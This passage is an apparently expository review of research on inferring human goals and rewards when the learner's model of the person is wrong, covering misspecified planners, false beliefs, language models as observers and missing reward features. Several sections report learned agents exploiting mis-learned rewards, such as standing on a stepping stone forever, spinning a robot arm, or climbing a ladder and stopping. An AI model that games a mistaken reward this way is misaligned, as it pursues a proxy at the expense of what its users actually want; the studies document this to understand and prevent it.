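Value-guided construal is much more restrictive. It lets people leave out real causes but not add things that don't exist, such as an imaginary beach. The learner in the worked example could recover Alice's taste because it had only two construals to consider. The restriction serves as what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or how they reason that can't be learned by observing them. They point out that people routinely agree about each other's motives, and conclude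 that people must share such assumptions.

### How much a wrong model of the person costs

An impossibility result for learners that assume nothing does not show how well a learner does when its assumptions are nearly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compared the error in the assumed policy with the error in the inferred reward. They measured the policy error by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

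Their negative result applies whenever actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data, any assumed model and any tolerance, however small, some possible demonstrator stays within that tolerance of the model everywhere but leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be biased in such a contrived way.

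Their good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a candidate reward moves away from the one that best fits an action, the log-probability of that action must fall away at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. Under that condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. They then bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person has the wrong dynamics, it is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times the largest disagreement about any action's results. With four actions, rewards up to 1 and γ at 0.9, that is 800 times the disagreement. A similar bound covers people who discount the future too steeply.

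The constant c reconciles this with the result that any error in the dynamics, however small, can produce an unlimited error in the reward. In the example of Nora's bus, a learner that assumes even odds gives her choices the same probability however much she prefers the park to the canal, so c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. If the learner assumes odds of 51 to 49, c is at most 0.0001 and 2/c is at least 20,000. The guarantee is therefore strong only where the data already constrain the reward well. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true reward is identifiable.

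In all their simulations, small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, a goal was worth an unknown amount, a nearer stopping place was worth 1, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going astray. Demonstrators underestimated that chance or cared too little about the future. In a lunar-lander game, simulated pilots misjudged how much a burst of power would accelerate the craft.

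Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play toward how they really played. The result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for the trade-offs between rewards that made Nora's case so difficult.

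### When irrational people are easier to read

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) built biased planners by altering one part of the equation for Q at a time. Replacing "highest" with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, and lowering the discount factor gives short-sightedness. Two of their biases, optimism and the illusion of control, change the probabilities of an action's outcomes. Chan and colleagues count these two as irrationality, but on the definitions above both are wrong construals.

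They tested the planners in 20 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner used exact Bayesian inference and knew which bias the demonstrator had. At some strength, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses let the learner infer the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator. With 30 observed steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

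A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four reward functions, which the learner considered equally likely. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, averaged over trials. A learner that gives all four equal probability scores 1.386.

| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Log loss |
|---|---|
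| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much she cared about speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her priorities. A driver who looked three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. Because the learner correctly modeled her as short-sighted, it could infer her priorities from whether she swerved, and it did about as well as if it had narrowed four candidates down to two.

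This matters for concept mismatch because two of the informative biases were errors about the world. A person with false beliefs about her situation isn't necessarily harder to learn from. If the learner knows what she believes, her mistakes can reveal what she was hoping for.

A learner that wrongly assumed every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. Modeling the right type of bias usually recovered much of the loss, even when the learner assumed the wrong strength. Chan and colleagues simulated all of their demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the learner's answer.

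### Learning the planner from data

A learner could try to infer the bias instead of guessing it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the reward function for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

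The demonstrators were twelve simulated planners in 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One planner was optimal, one gave in to temptation, one steered around it, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each learner had 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then computed the best plan for the inferred reward and measured what share of the available true reward that plan earned.

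| What the learner did | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, knowing some rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. The benefit was smaller than it appears, because the neural network planned inaccurately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program earned 98.1 percent, while the network trained with known rewards earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, learners need a compromise between learning biases freely and building in known ones.

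The bottom row illustrates the impossibility result in practice. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids with the walls rearranged. For the optimal demonstrator, the learner with no starting point predicted 72 percent of moves, and the one that started from an optimal planner predicted 64 percent. Yet the reward learned by the first was nearly worthless. Accurate prediction, even in new settings, is therefore poor evidence that a learner has learned what someone wants.

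The overconfident and underconfident planners have slightly wrong dynamics, so they are directly relevant to construals. An exact planner that assumed no bias still earned 97.5 and 98.9 percent when learning from them. Mild mistakes about the odds therefore did almost no harm, at least when the task was to find the best square and stay there. Noise did far more damage in this experiment: the learner that expected optimal play earned only 7 percent when learning from a noisy overconfident demonstrator. The theorem that a wrong noise level is harmless does not apply to this learner, because it covers learners that expect some noise. None of the twelve demonstrators was missing a distinction.

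### Taking means for ends

A learner can have the right construal and the right planner and still misread the reason for a choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with the example of a person who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, in which case she would rather have a healthier ice cream than more vegetables.

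The paper's main example has three places. The common place is worth 0 points, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to a stepping stone, which is worth −1 point per visit. From there the agent can stay as long as it likes or move to the goal, which is worth M points. After the goal, it returns to the common place.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. The best policy is always to move on, which earns about 0.97 points per step on average. Now a person who understands all this compares pairs of single moves, and judges each move by the reward it brings plus what she expects to follow. The learner assumes that she judges only the reward within the clip. With unlimited data, it ends up with these numbers, up to a constant that doesn't matter:

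| Place | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common place | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97 |
| Goal | 100 | 99 |

The learned reward for the stepping stone is high because the goal comes next. An agent trained on the learned rewards can collect 97 per step by standing on the stone forever, but only about 1.9 per step by moving on. It therefore stays and earns −1 per step in true reward, the worst average possible in this world. By Theorem 3 in the paper, this happens for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that M exceeds a threshold (only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01) and the comparisons link all three places.

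In this example, the agent stays on the stone even if the learner only partly confuses the two, inferring a reward function that is 95 percent true reward and 5 percent expected future reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The error in the example comes from the assumption about what a comparison measures. Nobody has a false belief or a missing concept, and the person doesn't plan badly. Learning from demonstrations with the usual likelihood wouldn't cause the error, because Q already includes future reward. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model of comparisons designed to remove that assumption.

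The theorems cover only this three-place world, but something similar has happened in a video game. An agent that learned its reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* from people had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### One error or two?

Concept mismatch can reasonably be seen as a kind of misspecified behavioral model. Hong and colleagues use the same theorem to bound the error from false beliefs about dynamics and from short-sightedness, and Chan and colleagues model both by modifying the same equation. Rane and colleagues call conceptual misalignment "a form of misspecified *inverse* planning". Any construal can be included in the model of the planner, since simplifying a map and then finding the best route is itself a way of getting from a reward to a policy. On this view, researchers should build better models of people, and a separate research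 program on concepts would duplicate that work.

One reason to treat the two errors separately is that they have different remedies. Accurate information can correct a person's false belief, after which even a simple learner will interpret her behavior correctly, but it does little to change a habit. The planning fallacy is hard to classify this way. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student has a false belief about how long the work takes, which accurate information would correct. But if the student is just as optimistic about the next paper, the learner needs a model of how the student forms such beliefs, which belongs with the planner.

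The remedies also differ in whether they apply in new settings. A learner that has estimated how short-sighted someone is can reasonably use that estimate when she moves to another town. Knowing that she has a false belief about one door in the first town won't help there. But if she lacks a distinction, she would still lack it in the new town, so that correction would still apply.

A stronger objection is that a construal can be modeled as part of the planner only when the learner draws at least as many distinctions as the person does. Every planner in Shah and colleagues' experiments takes the world as the learner describes it and returns an action for each of the learner's states. That works for Alice, because a learner that represents unlocked doors can also represent someone who ignores them. It fails for the robot that has one category for plates, because the best planner it can fit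 to the cook chooses a cupboard at random. More demonstrations will improve its estimate of how often the cook uses each cupboard, and a richer theory of human bias will give it more ways to attribute the cook's choices to carelessness. The robot needs the distinction between meat and dairy before any model of how the cook plans can help.

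## Experiments on inferring goals from people who see the situation differently

Most experiments on inferring goals involve an easier problem than the one the kitchen robot faces. The observer already has every distinction it needs and must work out that the person it is watching has missed one or believes something false. Researchers have tested algorithms, human judges and, more recently, language models on this problem.

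### Twelve paths through three grids

Rane and colleagues tested joint inference on three small grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some three-by-three blue blocks. Some blocks had notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. The four simulated demonstrators preferred either pink or yellow, and either noticed the notches or treated every block as solid. On one grid, any demonstrator could reach the pink goal. On the other two, blocks surrounded it, and the only way in was through a notch.

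Two learners inferred each demonstrator's preference from that demonstrator's three paths. The reward-only learner assumed everyone planned with the true map, while the joint learner allowed for both construals. Rane and colleagues also replayed the paths to 100 people, who judged whether each demonstrator realized the notches were passable and whether the demonstrator preferred pink to yellow.

| Demonstrator | Goals reached | Judges who got the preference right | Reward-only learner | Joint learner |
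|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | Pink three times | 99% | Right | Right |
| Misses notches, prefers pink | Pink once, yellow twice | 70% | Wrong | Right |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | Yellow three times | 98% | Right | Right |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | Yellow three times | 98% | Right | Right |

In the second row, the reward-only learner was confident in the wrong answer because the walker had gone to yellow more often. This is the only row that distinguishes the two learners. It also is the only one that distinguishes judges who thought about notches from judges who counted visits, since counting gives the right answer in the other three. Thirty of the 100 judges gave the answer counting gives.

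Seventy percent is well above chance, but the instructions told the judges that notches can be hard to see and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to the notches. They also said that people always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. Under those rules, the one grid where the walker could reach both goals is enough to identify the preferred one. Rane and colleagues conclude that people are "highly adept at reasoning about construals", which is generous, because their result shows only that most people can use a construal that someone has just described to them.

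The paper also reports that the joint learner's inferences had a correlation of 0.970 with the judges', compared with 0.757 for the reward-only learner. Each correlation was calculated from four data points. By the Fisher transformation, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.970 runs from about 0.13 to almost 1.

The two correlations differ only because of the second row. On a scale where 1 means every judge said "pink" and −1 means every judge said "yellow", the judges' scores are 0.98, 0.40, −0.96 and −0.96. A learner that is always certain and correct scores 1, 1, −1 and −1, which correlates with the judges' scores at 0.970. If its second answer changes to −1, the correlation falls to 0.757. Learners that are always certain therefore reproduce both published correlations to three decimal places. The correlations add no information beyond the table, and they don't show that the joint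 learner is uncertain where people are.

The simulation itself is more convincing, though it favors the joint learner because the demonstrators had exactly the two construals on that learner's list. It isolates the cause of the error well, since the learners received the same paths and differed only in whether they allowed for missed notches.

### Explanations that people come up with themselves

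Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave their judges less help in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their algorithm infers a person's preferences together with false beliefs and one planning bias, hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 and the delay in days, a person values $100 today more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who discounts this way may set out for a healthy lunch and give in to donuts on the way. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this, while a *sophisticated* one does and may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

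Evans and colleagues drew a small neighborhood with two donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. On one path, a walker heads for the café but turns into a donut shop just before reaching it. On the other, the walker takes a long detour to the café.

In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was fully informed, and had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They rated several explanations of each path and gave the highest ratings to those in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

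In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier trips and were not told that the walker was well informed. The noodle shop on the detour was closed this time. The judges wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the donut path and 40 for the detour. They now cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One judge suggested that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The algorithm and the judges agreed on the three most likely types of explanation for each path.

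This is better evidence than the notches study that people consider false beliefs without prompting, because the instructions didn't mention them. It also shows that either a false belief or a planning quirk can explain the same walk. The detour could be taken by a café-lover who knows she has a weakness for donuts, or by a noodle-lover who hasn't heard that the noodle shop is closed. These two people would want different things from a helper.

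The third experiment provides much weaker evidence. Fifty people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54 percent of them inferred that the walker preferred the café. The algorithm gave that preference a probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues present the agreement as support for their model and give a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 7 points. But with 50 people, 7 points is roughly one standard error, and the 95 percent interval is about 14 points either way. Random guessing could easily have produced the result. The experiment does show that many people didn't simply infer a preference for the most frequent choice, but it doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the café.

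### Wanting a truck that isn't there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough study of how people make these inferences. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots for the trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

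People who watch this say that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene. An observer who assumed that the man knew where the trucks were would have no good explanation for his walk.

Baker and colleagues model the observer as reasoning backward from the student's route to the beliefs and desires that caused it. In the model, what the student can see changes his beliefs, and his beliefs and desires together determine where he walks, with a small penalty for each step. The observer considers many combinations of initial beliefs and desires and judges how well each explains the whole route. Unlike a fixed construal, the student's beliefs change along the way, when he comes around the corner and sees the wrong truck.

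In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The second used food carts instead of trucks, and 176 people had to work out where three carts were from a walker's route. They knew which food he liked best, next best and least, and that either of his two favorites might be closed. For instance, if he looked at one cart, checked another and returned to the first, the other cart probably sold his favorite food but was closed.

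Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with their full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Model of the observer | Desires (trucks) | Beliefs (trucks) | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

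The model in the second row is the closest to standard inverse reinforcement learning. It does poorly at inferring both desires and beliefs, so an observer who doesn't allow for false beliefs also gets a worse account of what people want.

In the last row, simple movement cues predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did. But those cues needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and 48 new ones for the carts, where they still did much worse. The desire ratings also provide less evidence than the number of scenarios suggests, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and the full model predicted almost none of the variation within a type. Baker and colleagues also left out five further scenarios that made no sense for a rational walker, so the good fit applies to people who plan sensibly given their beliefs.

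### Learning a player's private physics

A person watching the student can guess what he believes because people know roughly what someone can see from behind a building. Reddy and colleagues wanted an algorithm that learns false beliefs from behavior, including beliefs nobody has listed in advance.

A player who presses the left arrow key may want to go left, or she may want to go down and think that the left key takes her down. If the researchers know that her target is directly below her, only the second explanation makes sense. The method therefore starts with tasks whose rewards are known. Without them, different combinations of beliefs and goals could explain the same key presses.

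One known task isn't enough, because the algorithm could explain all of a user's behavior by assigning her the belief that every key will take her to the target. With several targets, that explanation fails, since a single set of beliefs about the keys has to account for her behavior on all of them. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that in practice not knowing the rewards usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

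The algorithm searches for one set of dynamics, shared by all the tasks, and a set of Q-values for each task. It chooses them to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula, with a penalty whenever the Q-values don't follow from the known rewards and the candidate dynamics. The resulting dynamics are the player's *internal dynamics*, meaning what she thinks her actions do. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can then use them in place of the real dynamics when she does a task with an unknown reward.

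Reddy and colleagues first tried this on a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The simulated player mixed up what the four arrow keys did, so she might press "left" to go down. The algorithm inferred her beliefs more accurately when it had data from more tasks. The researchers then hid the reward. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn it when given the real dynamics, but succeeded when given the dynamics inferred from her behavior. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs simultaneously, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

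Simultaneous estimation failed while Rane and colleagues' joint learner did well, probably because their learner had far fewer possibilities to consider. The experimenters had already narrowed what the person might believe to two construals, whereas a full table of beliefs about a 49-square grid with four actions has 9,604 entries.

In the second part of the study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. The possible landing sites served as the known tasks, and the algorithm chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics. The algorithm found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it does.

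The program used this finding to help players. Whenever a player pressed a key, it worked out where she expected the craft to go and fired whichever thrusters would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

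These are large effects for 12 people, but it isn't clear that the algorithm found a false belief. A player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls, but can't react in time, also plays as if it fell more slowly. Her errors would come from a limit on her planning. Asking players to predict where a craft would be a second later, without flying it, would separate the two explanations. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which would make landing easier for almost anyone.

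The players seemed to share similar misconceptions. Reddy and colleagues helped each player with a model fitted to earlier players' games, and report that a model fitted to the player's own unassisted games came out the same. If people's misconceptions are often this similar, a learner could estimate them from a few volunteers and apply them to everyone else. However, the study with people didn't test the inference of unknown rewards, so the only evidence for that comes from the simulated player with the scrambled keys.

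### Who knows the right answer

As Chan and colleagues recognized, experimenters can check the goal a learner infers only if they know what the demonstrator wants, so many of them use a simulated demonstrator. This means they also choose which mistakes the demonstrator makes.

Evans and colleagues and Baker and colleagues instead used human judgment as the standard. This tests whether an algorithm interprets behavior as people do, but not whether the interpretation is correct. The student in the food-truck study is a triangle on a screen and has no real food preferences to check the inferences against. Baker and colleagues warn that people may assume others are acting rationally when they aren't. An algorithm that copied human observers would make the same error, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

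A compromise is to assign real people a goal, let them misunderstand the situation in their own way, and test whether a learner can recover the goal. Hong and colleagues did this by inferring the position of the landing pad from ten people's games. Nobody has yet done it with richer goals and people who lack a relevant distinction, which is the case that matters most here.

These small worlds also can't show how common the errors are, because the experimenters choose the layouts. As in Alice's town, the reward-only learner's answer depends on the layout, and Rane and colleagues put the pink goal behind notches on two grids out of three.

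### From grids to traffic

Later experiments used larger environments. Banerjee and colleagues first tested their method for estimating what drivers ignore on a toy road, then on ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They took a driving program trained to handle any scene and made it inattentive by hiding vehicles from it. In one scene, a program that could see only an irrelevant car behind it drove straight for its destination and crashed.

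They then simulated 215 drivers who differed in which vehicles tended to catch their attention, depending on how those vehicles were moving. The method recovered these tendencies reliably from 80 drives per driver, about 12 minutes in total. This approach scales better because hiding a car from a trained program takes much less computation than working out a new plan for every construal. But each simulated driver attended to only one other vehicle at a time, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 construals instead of the 32,768 possible sets. As on the toy road, the method was given the drivers' rewards, and the experiment included no human drivers.

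Another way to limit the number of possibilities is to represent the person's beliefs about each object separately. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a planner that stores one set of probabilities for each object's location. For ten objects that could each be in ten places, it needs 100 numbers instead of the ten billion needed to cover every arrangement. This assumes that beliefs about different objects are independent, which is false for someone who thinks her wallet is with her keys, wherever they are.

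Experimenters usually choose what the learner considers. *AutoToM* (2025) instead uses a program that proposes which mental variables, such as beliefs or goals, a model of the person should contain, and revises the proposal before inferring the values of those variables. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether beliefs matter in a particular scene, but the program still has to come up with the right belief.

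Most of these studies also leave out other people. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) argues that models can't explain what observers infer about goals and costs in everyday shared activities unless they represent the relationship between the people involved. For example, a junior employee who eats at a steakhouse with her boss every Friday may not like steak. An observer who mistakes them for friends can misread her choice, even with a perfect map and full knowledge of what each of them can see. The study used the same model structure to infer desires, beliefs about the physical setting and beliefs about the social setting.

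### Language models as observers

Language models contain a lot of information about restaurants, bosses and locked doors, so they might be able to generate the possibilities that researchers have had to write by hand. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham tested this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a variant of the food-truck story.

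A diner moves through a series of rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. From the first room, the diner can see only the Chinese one. The diner goes on to the third room, sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the diner prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o included this explanation in a list of 20 hypotheses it wrote about the diner's tastes.

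When Gelpí and colleagues directly asked GPT-4o for the probability of each hypothesis, it assigned the correct one an average of 1.2 percent over ten runs, compared with the 5 percent it would have received if all hypotheses were treated as equally likely. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the figure to 11.9 percent. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, produced 3.7 and 0.3 percent, and with both the model grew more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food. Like the reward-only learner in the grids, it favored the place where the person ended up.

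Gelpí and colleagues then had GPT-4o estimate, for each hypothesis and each step, how likely a diner with those tastes would be to make each possible move, given what was visible from that room. They combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. This method raised the probability of the right hypothesis to 48.4 percent. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned away from it anyway, the same method correctly gave that hypothesis a probability of only 0.3 percent.

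The first study covers one route in two versions of the world, and newer models may not need the extra structure. The comparison is still useful because the model had the information to make the inference but didn't use it until the procedure made it consider the diner's view at every step. The prompt also stated which restaurants were visible from each room, which an observer in ordinary life would have to work out.

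Many more studies have given language models false-belief tests, in which a character in a story believes something that the reader knows is false. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 17 of the studies it covered, or 34.7 percent, compared the models with people on the same task. These tests also measure only part of the ability a value learner needs. The model usually reads what the character has seen and has to say what the character believes, whereas a value learner has to infer what someone believed and wanted from what they did.

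Language models are unreliable even at the easier part of this problem, recognizing when someone has a false belief. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), one study found that GPT-4 solves about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, but other work found that models that pass a classic test don't always pass a reworded version. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Small changes can remove the false belief. If the bag is transparent, for instance, the person can see the popcorn, but a model may still say that they expect chocolate.

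The review reports that researchers traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. An observer that doesn't realize a woman can see the popcorn inside a transparent bag will get her beliefs wrong, however well it reasons about beliefs in general, and will then misread why she reached for the bag.

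## Reward learning when the learner lacks the features people care about

An observer can correct its mistake about the popcorn once it takes into account that the bag is transparent. A learner with no feature for what a person cares about can't correct itself this way, because none of the reward functions it considers describes what the person wants. Suppose a woman teaches a robot to carry coffee across her kitchen and wants it to keep the cup away from her body. The robot can score a path by its efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but not by its distance from people.

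### How a correlated feature replaces the missing one

Suppose she repeatedly chooses between two paths, with the furniture arranged differently each time, and takes the path farther from her body 90 percent of the time. In 80 percent of the arrangements, that path is also farther from the laptop, which she doesn't care about. If the robot considers only the distance to the laptop, it finds that she takes the path farther from the laptop with frequency

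0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone would choose this way if avoiding the laptop were worth ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05 points. The robot therefore infers that she wants to protect the laptop, and observing more of her choices only makes that estimate more precise. The error does little harm while the laptop stays on her side of the table. If she moves it to the other side, the robot will swing the coffee toward her.

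A robot that measured both distances would get the right answer from the same choices. In the 20 percent of arrangements where the two distances favor different paths, she passes closer to the laptop nine times in ten. Her choices fit only if distance from her body is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, and distance from the laptop is worth nothing. But if the two distances favored the same path in every arrangement, even this robot couldn't tell which one mattered, because any two weights that add up to 2.2 would predict the same choices. A learner can go wrong because it lacks a feature, which more data won't fix, or because its data never separate two features, which more varied data would fix.

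### Estimating how well the best explanation fits

The robot might at least notice that it explains her choices badly. Bobu and colleagues built a robot that does this by estimating β, which designers usually fix in advance, together with the feature weights θ:

P(θ, β | path) ∝ P(θ, β) × exp(−β × cost of the path under θ) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible path under θ)

The weight vector θ always has length 1, so larger weights can't substitute for a larger β. If the person's path is close to the best one under some θ, a high β makes that path probable. If the path looks poor under every θ, the robot can explain it only with a β near 0. All paths are then nearly equally likely, and the robot learns almost nothing about the weights from the demonstration. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate of β *situational confidence*.

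In the coffee example, a robot that measured both distances would estimate β at 2.2, while the robot that measures only the laptop distance would estimate it at 1.05. If the two distances favored the same path in only half the arrangements, the second robot's estimate would fall to 0. If they always favored the same path, it would rise to 2.2, matching the first robot's. Situational confidence therefore measures how well the available features predict what someone does, whether or not they are the person's reasons.

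Bobu and colleagues tested the method with twelve people, who guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
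|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high confidence, from paths that happened to avoid it; low confidence from the others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single path, but right from all twelve together |

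In the third case, the method misses the most important error. Some people moved the cup around their bodies on a route that also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred that they were trying to avoid the laptop. Combining all twelve demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had moved the cup close to the laptop. The robot could detect the error only because people had taken different routes.

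In the fourth case, the method lost confidence even though the robot had the feature. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every point on the path, so its ideal path dropped straight down and then ran just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually. Their concept of staying close to the table was slightly different from the robot's.

Low confidence can have different causes. Two people who were supposed to avoid the laptop came too close to it, which lowered the group's most probable value of β, the confidence measure, from about 100 to about 1. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

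### Learning less from pushes the robot can't explain

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The robot then has to estimate its confidence quickly, so Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / ( 2λ × ( ‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖² ) )

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes little effort, so the estimate is high. Someone who twists a tilted cup upright may also nudge it toward the table. If the robot measures only distance from the table, a much lighter push would have changed that distance by the same amount, so the estimate is low.

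The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that its features explain the push. An ordinary learner treats this probability as 1, so it learns fully from every push. To calibrate the probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from twelve other people whose aims they knew.

In the main study, twelve more people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for the fault, and the version that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the intended path than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). In the other half, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the confidence-estimating robot (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

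The ratings make sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still holds the cup at the wrong angle. Teaching it the missing feature is a separate problem. The method is most useful when a robot could ask for clarification or when a wrong lesson would have serious consequences.

The robot had only three features in the first study, so it was often clear when it couldn't explain people's behavior. A larger set of possible rewards will almost always contain one that fits the behavior, so Bobu and colleagues expect that detecting a missing feature will require more human input and greater variety in it.

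### Good predictions from the wrong features

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied neural networks that learn a reward function from comparisons. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of simulated robot movements using a known reward function, so the researchers could check the learned reward exactly. They trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

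| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on an arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the badly behaved robot above the well-behaved one, so training had successfully maximized a reward that was wrong. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding data, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, where moving it toward the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot trained on this reward moved the spoon toward the mouth and even behind the person's head.

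The network had all the information it needed in these tasks, but its training data did little to distinguish the real goal from features correlated with it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this with the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

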